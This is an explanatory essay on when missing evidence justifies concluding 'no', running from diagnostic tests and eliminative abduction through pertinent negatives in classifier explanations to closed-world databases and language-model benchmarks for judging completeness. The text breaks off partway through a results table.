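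A low starting risk can make a mediocre test look good. *Assessing D-dimer test specificity for pulmonary embolism diagnosis in emergency departments* describes 1,316 emergency patients, of whom 8.4% had an embolism. Of those who tested negative, 97.4% had no embolism, which the study calls "excellent". But 91.6% of the patients had no embolism, so a doctor who always answered "no embolism" without looking at the test would have been right nearly as often. The test's sensitivity was only 87.4%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a patient with a 50% starting risk would still have a risk above 20% after a negative result.

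### The argument by elimination

Excluding embolism does not establish what the patient has. For that, doctors often reason by elimination, a form of abductive inference that philosophers call eliminative abduction. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The true explanation is on the list of hypotheses.
2. Every hypothesis on the list except one predicted a sign that is missing.
3. If the sign had been there, the observer would have seen it.
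4. So the one remaining hypothesis is true.

If the premises are certain, the conclusion follows. In practice, a disease produces its signs only some of the time, and observers miss some of the signs that do appear. If pneumonia produced a certain sign in 90% of patients and doctors noticed it in 80% of those, the sign would be missing from the notes of 28% of patients with pneumonia. An argument that excludes four rivals in this way could be wrong about any of them.

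People can sometimes test whether they would have noticed a sign if it had been there. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* gives the example of a shopper looking for durian, a very strong-smelling fruit. The shopper smells nothing and suspects the shop has no durian, but then wonders whether their nose is at fault. They sniff a mandarin and find that their sense of smell works. Laboratories do the same with a positive control, a sample they know contains the substance they are testing for. The ships that listened for Flight 447's beacons had no such way to check that the beacons were working.

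Some diagnostic criteria, including those for a number of sleep disorders, require that the symptoms are "not better explained" by another condition. *Investigation of the "Not Better Explained" Diagnosis Criteria in Sleep Disorder Classifications* (2026) finds that this criterion relies on clinical judgement, without explicit rules for deciding which condition causes what, and that it is hard to apply because patients often have several conditions at once. Excluding a rival because another condition explains the symptoms is riskier than excluding it because an expected sign is missing. A missing sign counts against embolism whatever else the patient has, but finding pneumonia may only make embolism seem unnecessary as an explanation, since a patient can have both.

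### The best of a bad lot

The premise that the list is complete has drawn the most criticism from philosophers. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen objected that inference to the best explanation chooses only among hypotheses that somebody has thought of, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". To believe the winner, a person must already think that the truth is more likely than not among the candidates, and comparing them with each other gives no reason to think so.

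Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) makes the worry more concrete with cases from the history of science. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on a theory by elimination when no one had thought of a serious alternative that the evidence of the time also supported. Darwin, for example, explained heredity by supposing that the parts of a parent's body give off particles that form the same parts in the child. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives and applies it mainly to fundamental theories, where people have little idea how many possibilities there are.

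Peter Lipton's *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993) replies to van Fraassen's argument, which grants that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have and denies only that they have reason to think the truth is among them. Lipton argues that these two claims conflict. Scientists use background theories to rank new ones, and the ranking is reliable only if those background theories are largely correct. But scientists chose the background theories by the same method, as winners of earlier comparisons. If the rankings are reliable, the truth must often have been among the candidates. Lipton adds that anyone can make a list complete by comparing a theory with its negation, since one of the two must be true.

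Lipton's first argument seems to work against a general distrust of inference to the best explanation, but it doesn't show that any particular list of candidate explanations includes the right one. A doctor may belong to a profession with an excellent record and still have left the right disease off the list. Comparing a theory to its negation is difficult because "not pneumonia", for example, covers hundreds of conditions, so it is hard to say how likely the absence of the signs would be if the patient did not have pneumonia.

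Giving causes not on the list a rough probability is better than giving them none. Suppose a doctor gives disease A a probability of 60%, disease B 30%, and anything else 10%. Disease A produces a particular sign 95% of the time, the other possibilities never do, and the patient doesn't have the sign.

| Hypothesis | At the start | A's sign is missing | B's sign is missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
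| Disease A | 60% | 7% | 21% |
| Disease B | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| Something else | 10% | 23% | 69% |

A doctor who had left out "something else" would have put B at 91% after the first missing sign. The last column assumes that B also had a 95% chance of producing a sign of its own, which is missing as well. By then the most likely explanation is one that nobody has named. (A's probability rises again because B has lost ground, though it stays well below where it started.)

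In 1981, five previously healthy young men in Los Angeles fell ill with *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. The disease was almost unknown except in people with severely weakened immune systems, and the men had none of the usual causes of immune weakness, such as cancer treatment. The cause was HIV, which no doctor could have listed because nobody had discovered it yet. Their doctors noticed that the familiar explanations had failed and published a report, which was better than settling for the least bad explanation.

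Exclusions are less vulnerable to an incomplete list of possible causes. *Diagnosis and causal explanation in psychiatry* argues that a diagnosis of major depression can be useful because it rules out some causes, even if it does not identify one. If an underactive thyroid is not causing the low mood, thyroid hormone will probably not help, and if a brain tumour is not causing it, the patient does not need a neurosurgeon. These conclusions hold even if the true cause is missing from the list.

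### Predicted and absent, or predicted and not checked

A predicted sign that nobody has checked for is not evidence for or against a diagnosis. If a patient has a fever and nobody has looked at the skin, a disease that always causes a fever and a rash should rank no lower than one that causes only a fever.

Automatic explanations can easily blur this difference. *Explanatory argumentation in natural language for correct and incorrect medical diagnoses* (2024) proposes a template for explaining why a diagnosis is wrong. The program looks up the symptoms of the incorrect diagnosis in a medical database, removes those it detects in the case description, and writes that the diagnosis "has to be discarded" because the patient does not show the rest. This is a sensible way to find expected signs, and the template also names the symptoms that occur in all patients with the disease or in 80% to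 99% of them. But a symptom can be missing from a description because nobody asked about it. Even if a doctor did look, the absence of a symptom that occurs in 80% of patients with the disease divides the odds of the disease by at most five, which is usually too little to discard the diagnosis.

*A Symbolic Inference System for AI Decision Support* (2026) takes a more careful approach to diagnosing a visual impairment in children that originates in the brain. The system represents a documented normal finding separately from an examination with no recorded result, which counts neither for nor against a diagnosis. The researchers did not guess whether staff had skipped an examination or obtained an unreliable result, because the source table did not consistently show which had happened.

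### How people handle missing signs

People respond to both the amount of evidence behind an argument from absence and the reliability of its source. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) hold that the textbook examples of this supposed fallacy are weak arguments, not unsound ones. As Hahn and colleagues describe the experiment, participants judged short dialogues on two topics. The dialogues varied in whether the evidence was one study or 50, and in how strongly a character already believed the conclusion. Participants found negative arguments less convincing than positive ones, but more convincing with 50 studies than with one, and more convincing when the character already leaned towards the conclusion. All three results match the direction Bayes' theorem predicts.

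*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Hsu, Horng, Griffiths and Chater, 2017) examines the related problem of deciding whether an event that has not happened is impossible or just has not happened yet. The answer should depend on how surprising the absence would be if the event were possible. For example, an event with a 5% chance on each occasion will fail to appear in 20 occasions about 36% of the time, but one with a 30% chance will do so less than 0.1% of the time. In two experiments, the researchers varied how noticeable an absence was and asked people whether it was a coincidence or part of a pattern. People's judgments were consistent with a simple Bayesian model.

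Unchecked signs seem to give people more trouble. In *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010) gave 30 people problems about magic spells. One spell causes lumps and spots, and another causes lumps, spots and bumps. Daryl has lumps, and nobody knows whether Daryl has spots or bumps. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, participants chose the spell with fewer effects in 72% of such problems, the other spell in 7%, and neither in the rest. The researchers call this a preference for narrow *latent scope*, which means preferring explanations that predict fewer unobserved effects.

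That experiment alone does not show an error, because participants might have assumed that the narrower spell was more common. In a later version, the researchers told 26 people that each spell always caused its effects and that both were equally common, which makes the two equally likely. They had to pick one, and they picked the narrower spell 80% of the time. Other participants rated how likely an unchecked symptom was when only the broader spell could cause it. Their average rating was 0.03 on a scale from −3 to +3, so they apparently did not take "unknown" to mean "absent".

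In *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, Stephan (2023) suspected that the forced choice had produced much of the effect. In the scenario, half of a tribe are hunters, who carry spears, and half are spear fishermen, who carry spears and nets. You meet a tribesman with a spear, but you don't know whether he has a net. When 40 people had to choose, 80% chose "hunter". When 50 others could answer on a scale with "both equally likely" in the middle, 74% gave that answer, which is correct, and 24% leaned towards the hunter.

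Many of those who favoured the hunter wrote that a net is as easy to see as a spear, so they would have noticed one. Stephan tested this by replacing the spear with a feathered headdress and the net with a golden molar, which is hard to see. All 50 people who used the scale in this condition answered that the two were equally likely. The people who inferred that there was no net were applying the third premise of the argument by elimination, so it is hard to call their inference a bias.

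This explanation fits one of the experiments by Khemlani and colleagues less well. They told 25 people that some blood test results were delayed by a backlog at the laboratory, so a missing result had nothing to do with how easy the abnormality was to see. Participants could also rate the two diseases as equally likely, but they still rated the one with fewer predicted abnormalities higher, at 0.85 against 0.40 on the same scale. The difference is small, and a minority of participants could have produced it, but it suggests that some people rate a hypothesis lower when it makes predictions that nobody has checked.

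## What do missing features show when they explain a classifier's output?

Doctors choose pertinent negatives by asking which rival diagnoses the absence of a sign would rule out. A program can find what are also called pertinent negatives for a classifier, by looking for features that the input lacks and that would have changed the output. Both kinds answer a contrastive question, such as why a patient has bronchitis rather than pneumonia. The philosopher Peter Lipton worked out what an answer to such a question must contain.

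### Lipton's difference condition

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis but doesn't explain why Smith became ill and Jones did not. The absent factor must correspond to the cause cited. An invitation from Monash University explains why the philosopher David Lewis went there rather than to Oxford in 1979 if Oxford didn't invite him. Whether Cambridge invited him is irrelevant.

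Lipton calls this requirement the difference condition. As he states it, the missing event always belongs to the foil. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, point out that this excludes explanations such as "Daisy's plant died because she did not water it", where the missing event belongs to the fact. They amend the condition so that the missing event can belong to either the fact or the foil. If a strong swimmer dives in to help someone and a weak swimmer stays on the beach, the same difference in ability explains why one dived in and why the other did not.

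Their paper is mainly about a different problem, which is how to decide which absences explain an outcome. Suppose milk went off because Clover did not put it back in the fridge. It would also have stayed fresh if the Queen had put it back, yet nobody would mention the Queen. Lavelle and colleagues answer that the foil determines which absence matters, because the person asking has in mind a situation in which Clover does her usual chores. They also test any such explanation by checking whether the foil would follow if the missing thing were supplied. Watering a plant that had a fatal fungal disease would not have saved it, so the lack of water does not explain its death.

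That test is easy to run on a classifier because a program can add the missing feature and run the classifier again, whereas nobody can bring a plant back to life to try it.

### Searching for the smallest addition

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into an algorithm called the contrastive explanations method. The paper also brought the term "pertinent negative" from medicine into explainable AI. Given an input and the class a neural network assigned to it, the method looks for the smallest addition that would have changed the class. The explanation takes the form "the network chose this class because these features are present and those are absent."

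Call the input x₀ and the addition δ. The method looks for the δ that minimises

c · f(x₀, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

The first term rewards a change of class. The function f is the network's score for the original class minus the highest score of any other class, and it stops falling once the other class leads by a chosen margin κ. The weight c sets how much this term counts, and the program raises c tenfold whenever a round of search fails to change the class.

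The next two terms keep the addition small. ‖δ‖₁ is the total amount added, and penalising it pushes most entries of δ to exactly zero, so the explanation includes few features. ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared amounts, and penalising it discourages large changes to any one feature.

The last term keeps the result realistic. AE is an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress examples and rebuild them. It rebuilds inputs less accurately when they differ from its training data, so a large gap between x₀ + δ and its reconstruction suggests that the altered input doesn't look like real data. The researchers set γ to zero where they had no good autoencoder.

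Under a further rule, the search may only add to the input, so its answer is something the input lacks. If the input is a white digit on a black background, the search may brighten background pixels but may not erase any of the digit.

For example, suppose the network classifies an image as a 3, scoring 9 for "3" and 6 for "5", so f starts at 3. With κ at 0, f reaches zero when the two scores are equal. Suppose two additions achieve this: eight scattered single-pixel dots, or a ten-pixel line at the top of the digit, with each pixel brightened by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. With β at 0.1, as in the original experiments, the two size terms add up to 1.6 for the dots and 2.0 for the line, so the method would select the dots if it considered only size. But if the squared reconstruction error is 0.05 for the dots and 0.01 for the line, then setting γ to 100, as the original experiments also did,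 adds 5 to the total for the dots and 1 to the total for the line. The totals are now 6.6 for the dots and 3.0 for the line, so the method selects the line, and the explanation is that the image is a 3 and not a 5 because it has no line at the top.

These scores and costs are invented, but Dhurandhar and colleagues show an example where adding a short horizontal line at the top of a 3 turns it into a 5. In another example, an added line turns a 4 into a 9. The added lines were more pronounced with the autoencoder.

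A corresponding search finds *pertinent positives*, the smallest part of the input that is enough on its own to produce the same class. Here δ is the part of the input that is kept, and f now favors keeping the original class's score above the others. For the 3, the result is a set of bright pixels that the network still classifies as a 3.

### What the original experiments found

The digit network was 99.4% accurate, but the evidence for its explanations is mostly pictures that look sensible. In a second experiment, a network sorted a large company's invoices into low, medium and high risk with 91.6% accuracy. Experts judged the explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives and 90.3% of the pertinent positives. The acceptance rates were 86.6% for LIME and 88.2% for layerwise relevance propagation, two established methods that only highlight features of the input.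 For one high-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was that the vendor was not registered with the company and had no standard business number. The experts agreed that registration would have lowered the risk somewhat.

The experts judged whether a reason suited the classification, so their judgments don't show whether the vendor was unregistered or whether someone had failed to find its registration.

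The third experiment used brain scans of 147 people with autism and 146 without. The researchers examined five people whom the classifier labeled autistic. In all five, the pertinent negatives often involved connections of the default mode network, a group of brain regions that earlier studies had linked to autism. But the classifier was right only about 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so a faithful explanation of its output reveals little about autism.

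In all three experiments, adding the pertinent negative changed the class every time. Because the method discards any addition that fails to change the class, this result confirms only that the search always found one that did.

One medium-risk invoice shows how the method differs from Lipton's account. The method selected high risk as the foil because the invoice was closer to high risk than to low risk. The pertinent negative was therefore that the vendor was not on a list of forbidden parties, which doesn't explain why the invoice was not low risk to someone who wanted to know that.

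### A pertinent negative is a kind of counterfactual

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would alter the output, usually the smallest or easiest one. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that they would have been approved if they earned €300 more a month. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2020) shows that computing a pertinent negative amounts to computing a counterfactual explanation.

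They define the pertinent negative as the change δ with the smallest ‖δ‖₁ for which the classifier assigns x₀ + δ to a chosen class y′. If x₀ is the original input and x′ = x₀ + δ is the altered one, then ‖δ‖₁ is the distance between them. Finding the pertinent negative therefore means finding the nearest x′ that the classifier puts in class y′, which is the standard definition of a counterfactual explanation. Any algorithm for counterfactuals also works here, including fast ones with guarantees for simple models. Because y′ is chosen in advance, the user can also specify the foil.

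The argument relies on a looser definition of a pertinent negative than the original. Artelt and Hammer let δ be negative as well as positive, so the smallest change can remove something. For example, "The bank would have approved the loan if you did not have a second credit card" is a counterfactual about something present. A counterfactual is a pertinent negative in the original sense only if the search allows only additions. The reduction still holds under that restriction, and the search then identifies something absent.

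The difference matters in image explanations that swap part of one picture for part of another. A swap removes one thing and adds another, so either could have changed the class. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise whether an image contained a green pixel. A swap-based counterfactual method correctly identified the green pixel as the most important feature, but did not show whether the output relied on its presence or absence.

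Artelt and Hammer also describe a case where pertinent positives fail. If the classifier assigns an all-zero input to the same class as the original, the smallest sufficient part of the input is empty. For example, if a classifier labels a blank record healthy, the pertinent positive would be empty for every patient it labels healthy. Artelt and Hammer suggest giving only the pertinent negative in such cases. The empty pertinent positive is also useful to an overseer, because it shows that the classifier needs no findings to assign that class.

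### Missing assertions in a knowledge base

Missing items are easier to interpret in a symbolic system such as a knowledge base, which stores facts and general rules as logical statements. A program can derive conclusions from these statements. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) defines contrastive explanations, which answer questions such as why Alice got a job interview and Bob did not.

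In their example, anyone who is qualified and has published in a journal gets an interview, and anyone who leads a research group or has funding is qualified. The knowledge base records that Alice published in a journal, leads a group and has funding. It records that Bob published at AAAI, which it does not list as a journal, and that Bob is a postdoc. The explanation has three parts:

- what the two have in common: each has published somewhere
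- what is missing for Bob: that AAAI is a journal, and that Bob has funding
- conflicts: known facts about Bob that rule out the missing items (none here)

Adding the two missing statements would let the program derive that Bob gets an interview. Another explanation replaces funding with leading a group, but the rules don't allow postdocs to lead groups, so the fact that Bob is a postdoc becomes a conflict. The researchers generated questions for 81 realistic knowledge bases and computed explanations with minimal differences, meaning that no item could be dropped. These explanations listed between one and two missing statements on average and never more than six, partly because many of the records were simple.

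Koopmann and colleagues express the difference in English as "only Alice receives funding", which is more than the logic supports. A statement counts as missing when the program cannot derive it, but nothing in the knowledge base implies that Bob has no funding. He may have funding that nobody entered. It would be more accurate to say that the knowledge base contains no record of funding for Bob.

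*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also allows contrasts between two categories for the same person, such as why Bob counts as a theorist and not as an AI expert. In its example, Bob would be an AI expert if he either published in machine learning or worked in it. Whichever of these missing facts the explanation names, Bob could have qualified through the other.

### A fact about the classifier

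"The classifier did not choose pneumonia because there were no crackles" can mean that the output would have been different if the input had recorded crackles. A reader may also take it to mean that the absence of crackles is evidence against pneumonia, and that somebody listened for them. A computed pertinent negative supports only the claim about the output.

Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier that relied on a meaningless absence. Photographs of benign skin lesions in one public collection often contain coloured patches. The researchers exaggerated this pattern by training a network on images in which every benign lesion had a patch and no malignant one did. When they tested it on images without patches, it recognised 99% of the malignant lesions but only 4% of the benign ones. It had learned to call a lesion malignant when there was no patch. "There is no coloured patch" would be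 a correct pertinent negative for many of these classifications, even though the patches have nothing to do with cancer.

A standard correction penalises the network for relying on the patch when it predicts "benign". This raised average accuracy on images without patches from 51% to 77%. But when the researchers put patches on malignant lesions, the network recognised only 17% of them, because it still relied on the absence of a patch to predict "malignant". Penalising this second reliance as well raised the share recognised to 43% and average accuracy on images without patches to 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased images.

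In patient records, a missing feature may also mean that nobody checked for it. The Pima Indians Diabetes Database, which researchers often use to test classifiers, holds eight measurements for each of 768 women. *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* (2021) found that 48.7% of the insulin values, 29.56% of the skin-thickness values and 4.56% of the blood-pressure values were missing. The file stores these missing values as zeros.

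A made-up classifier shows how this affects an explanation. It computes the log-odds of diabetes as −6 + 0.035 × glucose + 0.01 × insulin and outputs "diabetes" when the probability is above 50%. A woman has a glucose level of 130, and nobody measured her insulin. The table gives the output for three possible entries in the insulin cell and the smallest rise in insulin that would change a "no diabetes" output.

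| Insulin cell | Risk according to the classifier | Rise in insulin needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0, because nobody measured it | 19% | 145 |
| 125, a typical value filled in | 45% | 20 |
| 200, from a later blood test | 63% | none, as the answer is already "diabetes" |

With zero entered for the missing insulin value, the pertinent negative is "no raised insulin". An overseer who tests this by entering 145 will see the answer change, so the explanation is correct about the classifier. But the woman's insulin is raised, and nobody had measured it when the classifier ran. As with the earlier zeros for fever and crackles, testing the classifier cannot reveal that this zero stands for a missing measurement. A separate column marking which values were measured would show this.

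If doctors order an insulin test mainly for patients they are worried about, a missing result predicts better health, and a classifier may learn to use it. The missing result is then evidence of how worried the doctors were, not of the patient's insulin level.

Published counterfactuals for this dataset can be misread in the same way. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which made such explanations popular, includes one stating that a person would have had a risk score of 0.51 if their insulin level had been 154.3, but it doesn't give the original level. If the stored value was a real measurement of 100, the counterfactual describes a change in the patient's body, but if it was a zero entered for a missing test, the counterfactual describes replacing a blank with a number.

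Researchers still handle these zeros in different ways. *Generalizable Diabetes Risk Stratification via Hybrid Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats implausible zeros as missing and replaces them with medians from its main training data. *A Copula Based Supervised Filter for Feature Selection in Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2025) describes the same zeros as literal values, "not NA placeholders" (NA commonly marks missing data). *RealAC* (2025), on generating realistic counterfactuals, asks for medical realism in a prompt that gives the range of blood pressure as 0 to 122 and of body mass index as 0 to 67.1, although an index of 0 would mean that the patient weighed nothing.

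### What counts as absent

Before a program can search for an absent feature, someone has to decide which value stands for "absent", often called the *baseline*. Amazon Web Services' *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* explains that the company's software models an absent feature by setting it to the baseline value, and warns that different baselines can give different explanations of the same prediction.

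For white digits on a black background, black is a natural choice to represent absence. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest the most common or the median pixel value. Hesse and colleagues object to equating absence with black pixels in natural images, because black pixels can carry meaning there. A black area might be a dog's nose or a shadow, so a network that reacts to it may be responding to something present. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that blacking out parts of an image pushed predictions towards unrelated classes, which made LIME's explanations inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. The paper proposes using transformer networks, because their design makes it more natural to leave parts out.

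Hesse and colleagues avoid choosing a baseline value by adding concepts to the input. They say that a unit in a network *encodes the absence* of a concept if adding the concept lowers the unit's activation. To test this on standard image classifiers, they pasted small patches into a corner of the images that activated each unit most. In the network VGG19, random patches lowered the average activation only from 2.98 to 2.68, but patches chosen for their inhibiting effect lowered it to 0.94. Units that responded to one dog breed were often inhibited by features of similar breeds.

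When the features are words, a missing feature can be represented by deleting the word, replacing it with a neutral token, or treating every word that does not occur in the text as absent. None of these methods tracks whether a clinical sign was absent. The note "no fever" contains the word "fever", so a classifier that only checks which words occur would treat fever as present. The same classifier would treat fever as absent in a note that never mentions temperature, even though only the first note reports that the patient had no fever. A program that searches for words to add also has a whole vocabulary to choose from, and the meaning of adding "crackles" to a note depends on whether "no" comes before it.

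Zero is a sensible baseline for a yes-or-no column in a table if it always means "no", but not for a measurement such as blood pressure. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about medical data generally, where an all-zero baseline often has no meaning. Artelt and Hammer allow a typical value instead, such as the average. It is reasonable to treat a feature as "off" when it is unremarkable, but a blood pressure near the average is a normal finding, not a missing one. If the program also fills gaps with the average, a normal result is again indistinguishable from a test that nobody ran.

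### More than one smallest answer

Even with a fixed baseline, there may be several equally small explanations. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a classifier with three yes-or-no features that answers "yes" if the first two are both present or if the third is. For example, it might flag pneumonia if a patient has a cough and a fever, or if the patient has crackles. A patient with only a cough gets "no", but adding either a fever or crackles would change the answer to "yes". "No fever" and "no crackles" are therefore both pertinent negatives, and if a program prints only one of them, the reader doesn't get to choose which.

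Real models have many more ties. The researchers explained 3,755 predictions made by ensembles of decision trees on 21 datasets. For each prediction, they tried to list every closest input with a different output, meaning those that changed the fewest features. They counted different new values of the same feature separately. The search did not finish within five minutes in 428 cases. In the rest, the median number of closest inputs was 19 and the largest was 17,697.

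Ignatiev and colleagues propose an explanation that also lists what has to stay the same. In the pneumonia example, adding crackles gives "yes" whatever the other features are, but adding a fever gives "yes" only if the cough remains. "No crackles" is therefore the more robust answer, which a list of missing features alone would not show. For the tree ensembles, the median explanation changed one feature and held seven others fixed, so a single absence typically explained an output only in combination with several other features. The method took a median of half a second and finished for every prediction.

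The contrastive explanations method's settings can also affect which missing features it reports. Suppose one addition changes a single feature by 1.0, another changes four features by 0.3 each, and both alter the class. With β at 0.1, the method's two size terms add up to 1.10 for the single change and 0.48 for the four small ones, so it reports four missing features. With β at 5, the totals are 6.00 and 6.36, so it reports one, even though the patient and the classifier are the same. Artelt and Hammer warn that the method's results can be highly sensitive to such choices.

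Switching to another method doesn't remove the problem. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets, found that none was best on every measure. Some changed the fewest features, while others stayed closer to the original input but sometimes produced combinations that rarely occur in real data. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) also finds no definitive best method, and describes running several and selecting one answer that balances the competing criteria. For someone checking a claim of absence, the full set of answers seems more useful than the selected one. If "no crackles" appears in all of them, the output depends on it under every method tried. If it appears in only one, the reader should know what the others contain instead.

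## When may silence in a record be read as 'no'?

In Koopmann and colleagues' example, the missing entry for Bob's funding could mean that he has no funding or that nobody recorded it. A program that answers questions from such a record needs a rule for missing entries, and computer scientists have worked with two opposite rules since the 1970s.

### Closed and open worlds

A fact missing from the record counts as false under the *closed-world assumption* and as unknown under the *open-world assumption*. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) named and defined both, using an airline as an example. The airline's database lists all its flights and the cities they connect. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, people rightly conclude that the flight doesn't go there, because an airline knows its own flights.

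In another of Reiter's examples, a database records which of four teachers teach which of three students. It holds four of the twelve possible pairs, and two of the teachers have no entry for student B. If someone asks who does not teach B, a closed-world program returns those two. An open-world program returns nobody, because no entry records that any teacher does not teach B. To get the natural answer from the open-world program, someone would have to enter the eight missing pairs as negative facts, and a large database would need far too many such facts.

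The closed-world assumption saves that work, but in Reiter's words it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". In the earlier coverage formula, this means setting both coverage and sensitivity to 100%, which gives a missing entry a likelihood ratio of 0.

Many databases also contain rules, so a fact can follow from the entries without being one of them. A program therefore has to try to derive a fact before treating it as missing. Such programs use *negation as failure*, a rule of inference that Clark (1978) described in *Negation as Failure*. Under this rule, a program concludes that a statement is false if every possible proof of it fails. The search covers only what the entries and rules imply, so a failed search is evidence about the world only if the entries and rules are complete.

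Closed-world reasoning can contradict the record. Suppose a record shows that either Ann or Ben approved a payment, but not which of them did. A program can't prove that Ann did, and it can't prove that Ben did, so it concludes that neither did. Reiter showed that this can't happen if the record is consistent and no statement in it offers a choice between positive facts.

In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) regard both the closed-world and open-world assumptions as extreme. Their example is a short record that lists Marie Curie's citizenship as Polish. If a user asks whether she was an Australian citizen, a closed-world program correctly answers "no", while an open-world program answers "unknown". But the record omits her French and Russian citizenships, so the closed-world program would wrongly deny those too. The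 open-world program avoids this mistake, but it can never answer "no" unless someone has entered negative facts. They consider the closed-world assumption reasonable for a company's database of its own employees and orders, or for a university where nobody becomes a student without formally signing up.

### Closing part of a record

A *local closed-world assumption* is the assumption that a record is complete for some kinds of fact, but not necessarily for others. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, used it in a program that plans and carries out tasks on a Unix computer. After running a command that lists all the files in a folder, the program can conclude that any unlisted file is not in that folder, even though it may have no information about other folders.

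The program keeps a second database of the areas where its information is complete. If a fact is missing from the main database, the program checks whether the second one covers that kind of fact. It answers "false" if so and "unknown" if not. Knowing where its information is complete also saves the program work. In another example, someone wants an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. Once the airline has supplied its complete list of flights and none is cheap enough, there is no point in contacting travel agents.

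A record can also become incomplete. If a program has recorded the length of every file in a folder and then compresses one of them, the record no longer contains that file's current length. Moving in a file of unknown length also makes the record incomplete, but moving a file out leaves it complete.

Someone still has to decide which parts of a record are complete. One shortcut is to assume that a record that lists any value for a property lists all of them. Razniewski and colleagues report that this is often true in practice, but in their example the single entry "Poland" would wrongly rule out France and Russia. A known total is a better guide. If Curie received 37 awards and the record lists two, or about 5%, the absence of a particular award is very weak evidence that she didn't receive it.

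*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives an example that applies all three assumptions to the same facts. A record states that a piece of software, Service F, passed its unit tests, but does not mention deployment approval. A rule states that a service may deploy to production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The question is whether Service F may deploy.

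| Assumption | Kinds of fact declared complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | None | Unknown |
| Closed world | All | No |
| Local closed world | Deployment approvals and permissions to deploy | No |

If the approvals were complete but nothing else was, the answer under ClosureBench's definitions would be "unknown". Service F would certainly lack approval, but the rule gives one way to get permission to deploy and doesn't exclude others. An explanation such as "Service F may not deploy because there is no approval on file" therefore depends on two assumptions: that the file contains every approval, and that approval is required.

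A record may be incomplete even if someone has declared it complete. If managers sometimes approve deployments by phone, a program can read every line of the approvals file and still miss an approval. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) treats reading all of the supplied text and having text that covers every channel through which an event could have happened as separate requirements, because meeting the first does not show that the second is met.

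### The record has to cover the question

A complete record can still be the wrong one. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give a condition that covers this case too. Let S(q) be the scope of the question, meaning everything it asks about, and S(E) the scope that the evidence describes. If the evidence doesn't contain the fact in question, "no" is justified only if:

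1. the evidence is complete for S(E), and
2. S(q) ⊆ S(E), meaning that S(E) contains all of S(q).

Otherwise the answer is "unknown". Min and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether any paper in any track of a fictional conference, MLConf 2024, had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". The same titles appear in three lists, and no title contains the phrase.

| Where the titles come from | Complete for its own scope? | Covers all tracks? | Answer |
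|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | No | Not established | Unknown |
| Official index of the whole conference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official index of the main track | Yes | No | Unknown |

If the question were about the main track, either the main-track index or the conference-wide index would justify "no", since evidence may cover more than the question does. However, none of the lists could show that nobody at the conference presented work on calibrated retrieval, because a paper's title may not mention its subject. This would be a common reason for a report of "no prior work" to be wrong, even after a perfect search of titles.

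Evidence can be useful even when the correct label is "unknown". Finding no match in a random 90% of the titles would make a matching paper much less likely, but the label would still be "unknown" because the condition depends on what the evidence establishes, and the other 10% could contain a match.

The condition also assumes that the lookup worked. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that software agents record whether a lookup succeeded and found nothing, failed, or returned outdated data. A failed lookup should never be read as "no", and a successful one that finds nothing should be read that way only if the source's coverage allows it.

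### When a model must judge completeness for itself

Min and colleagues built a test called CROWN-QA around this condition. Its main part has 2,500 matched pairs of made-up examples about academic records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal and policy rules, and catalogues. Both examples in a pair have the same question and the same listed facts, and neither includes the fact in question. In one, the evidence is complete and covers the question, so the right answer is "no". In the other, the right answer is "unknown", because the list is partial (in half of the pairs) or complete for the wrong scope (in the other half).

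The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5 with seven different prompts. They use *over-closure* to mean answering "no" when the evidence doesn't justify it, and *under-closure* to mean answering "unknown" when the evidence justifies "no". The plain prompt asked whether the absence justified answering "no" but gave no rule for deciding.

| Model, plain prompt | Over-closure | Under-closure | Pairs with both answers right |
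|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
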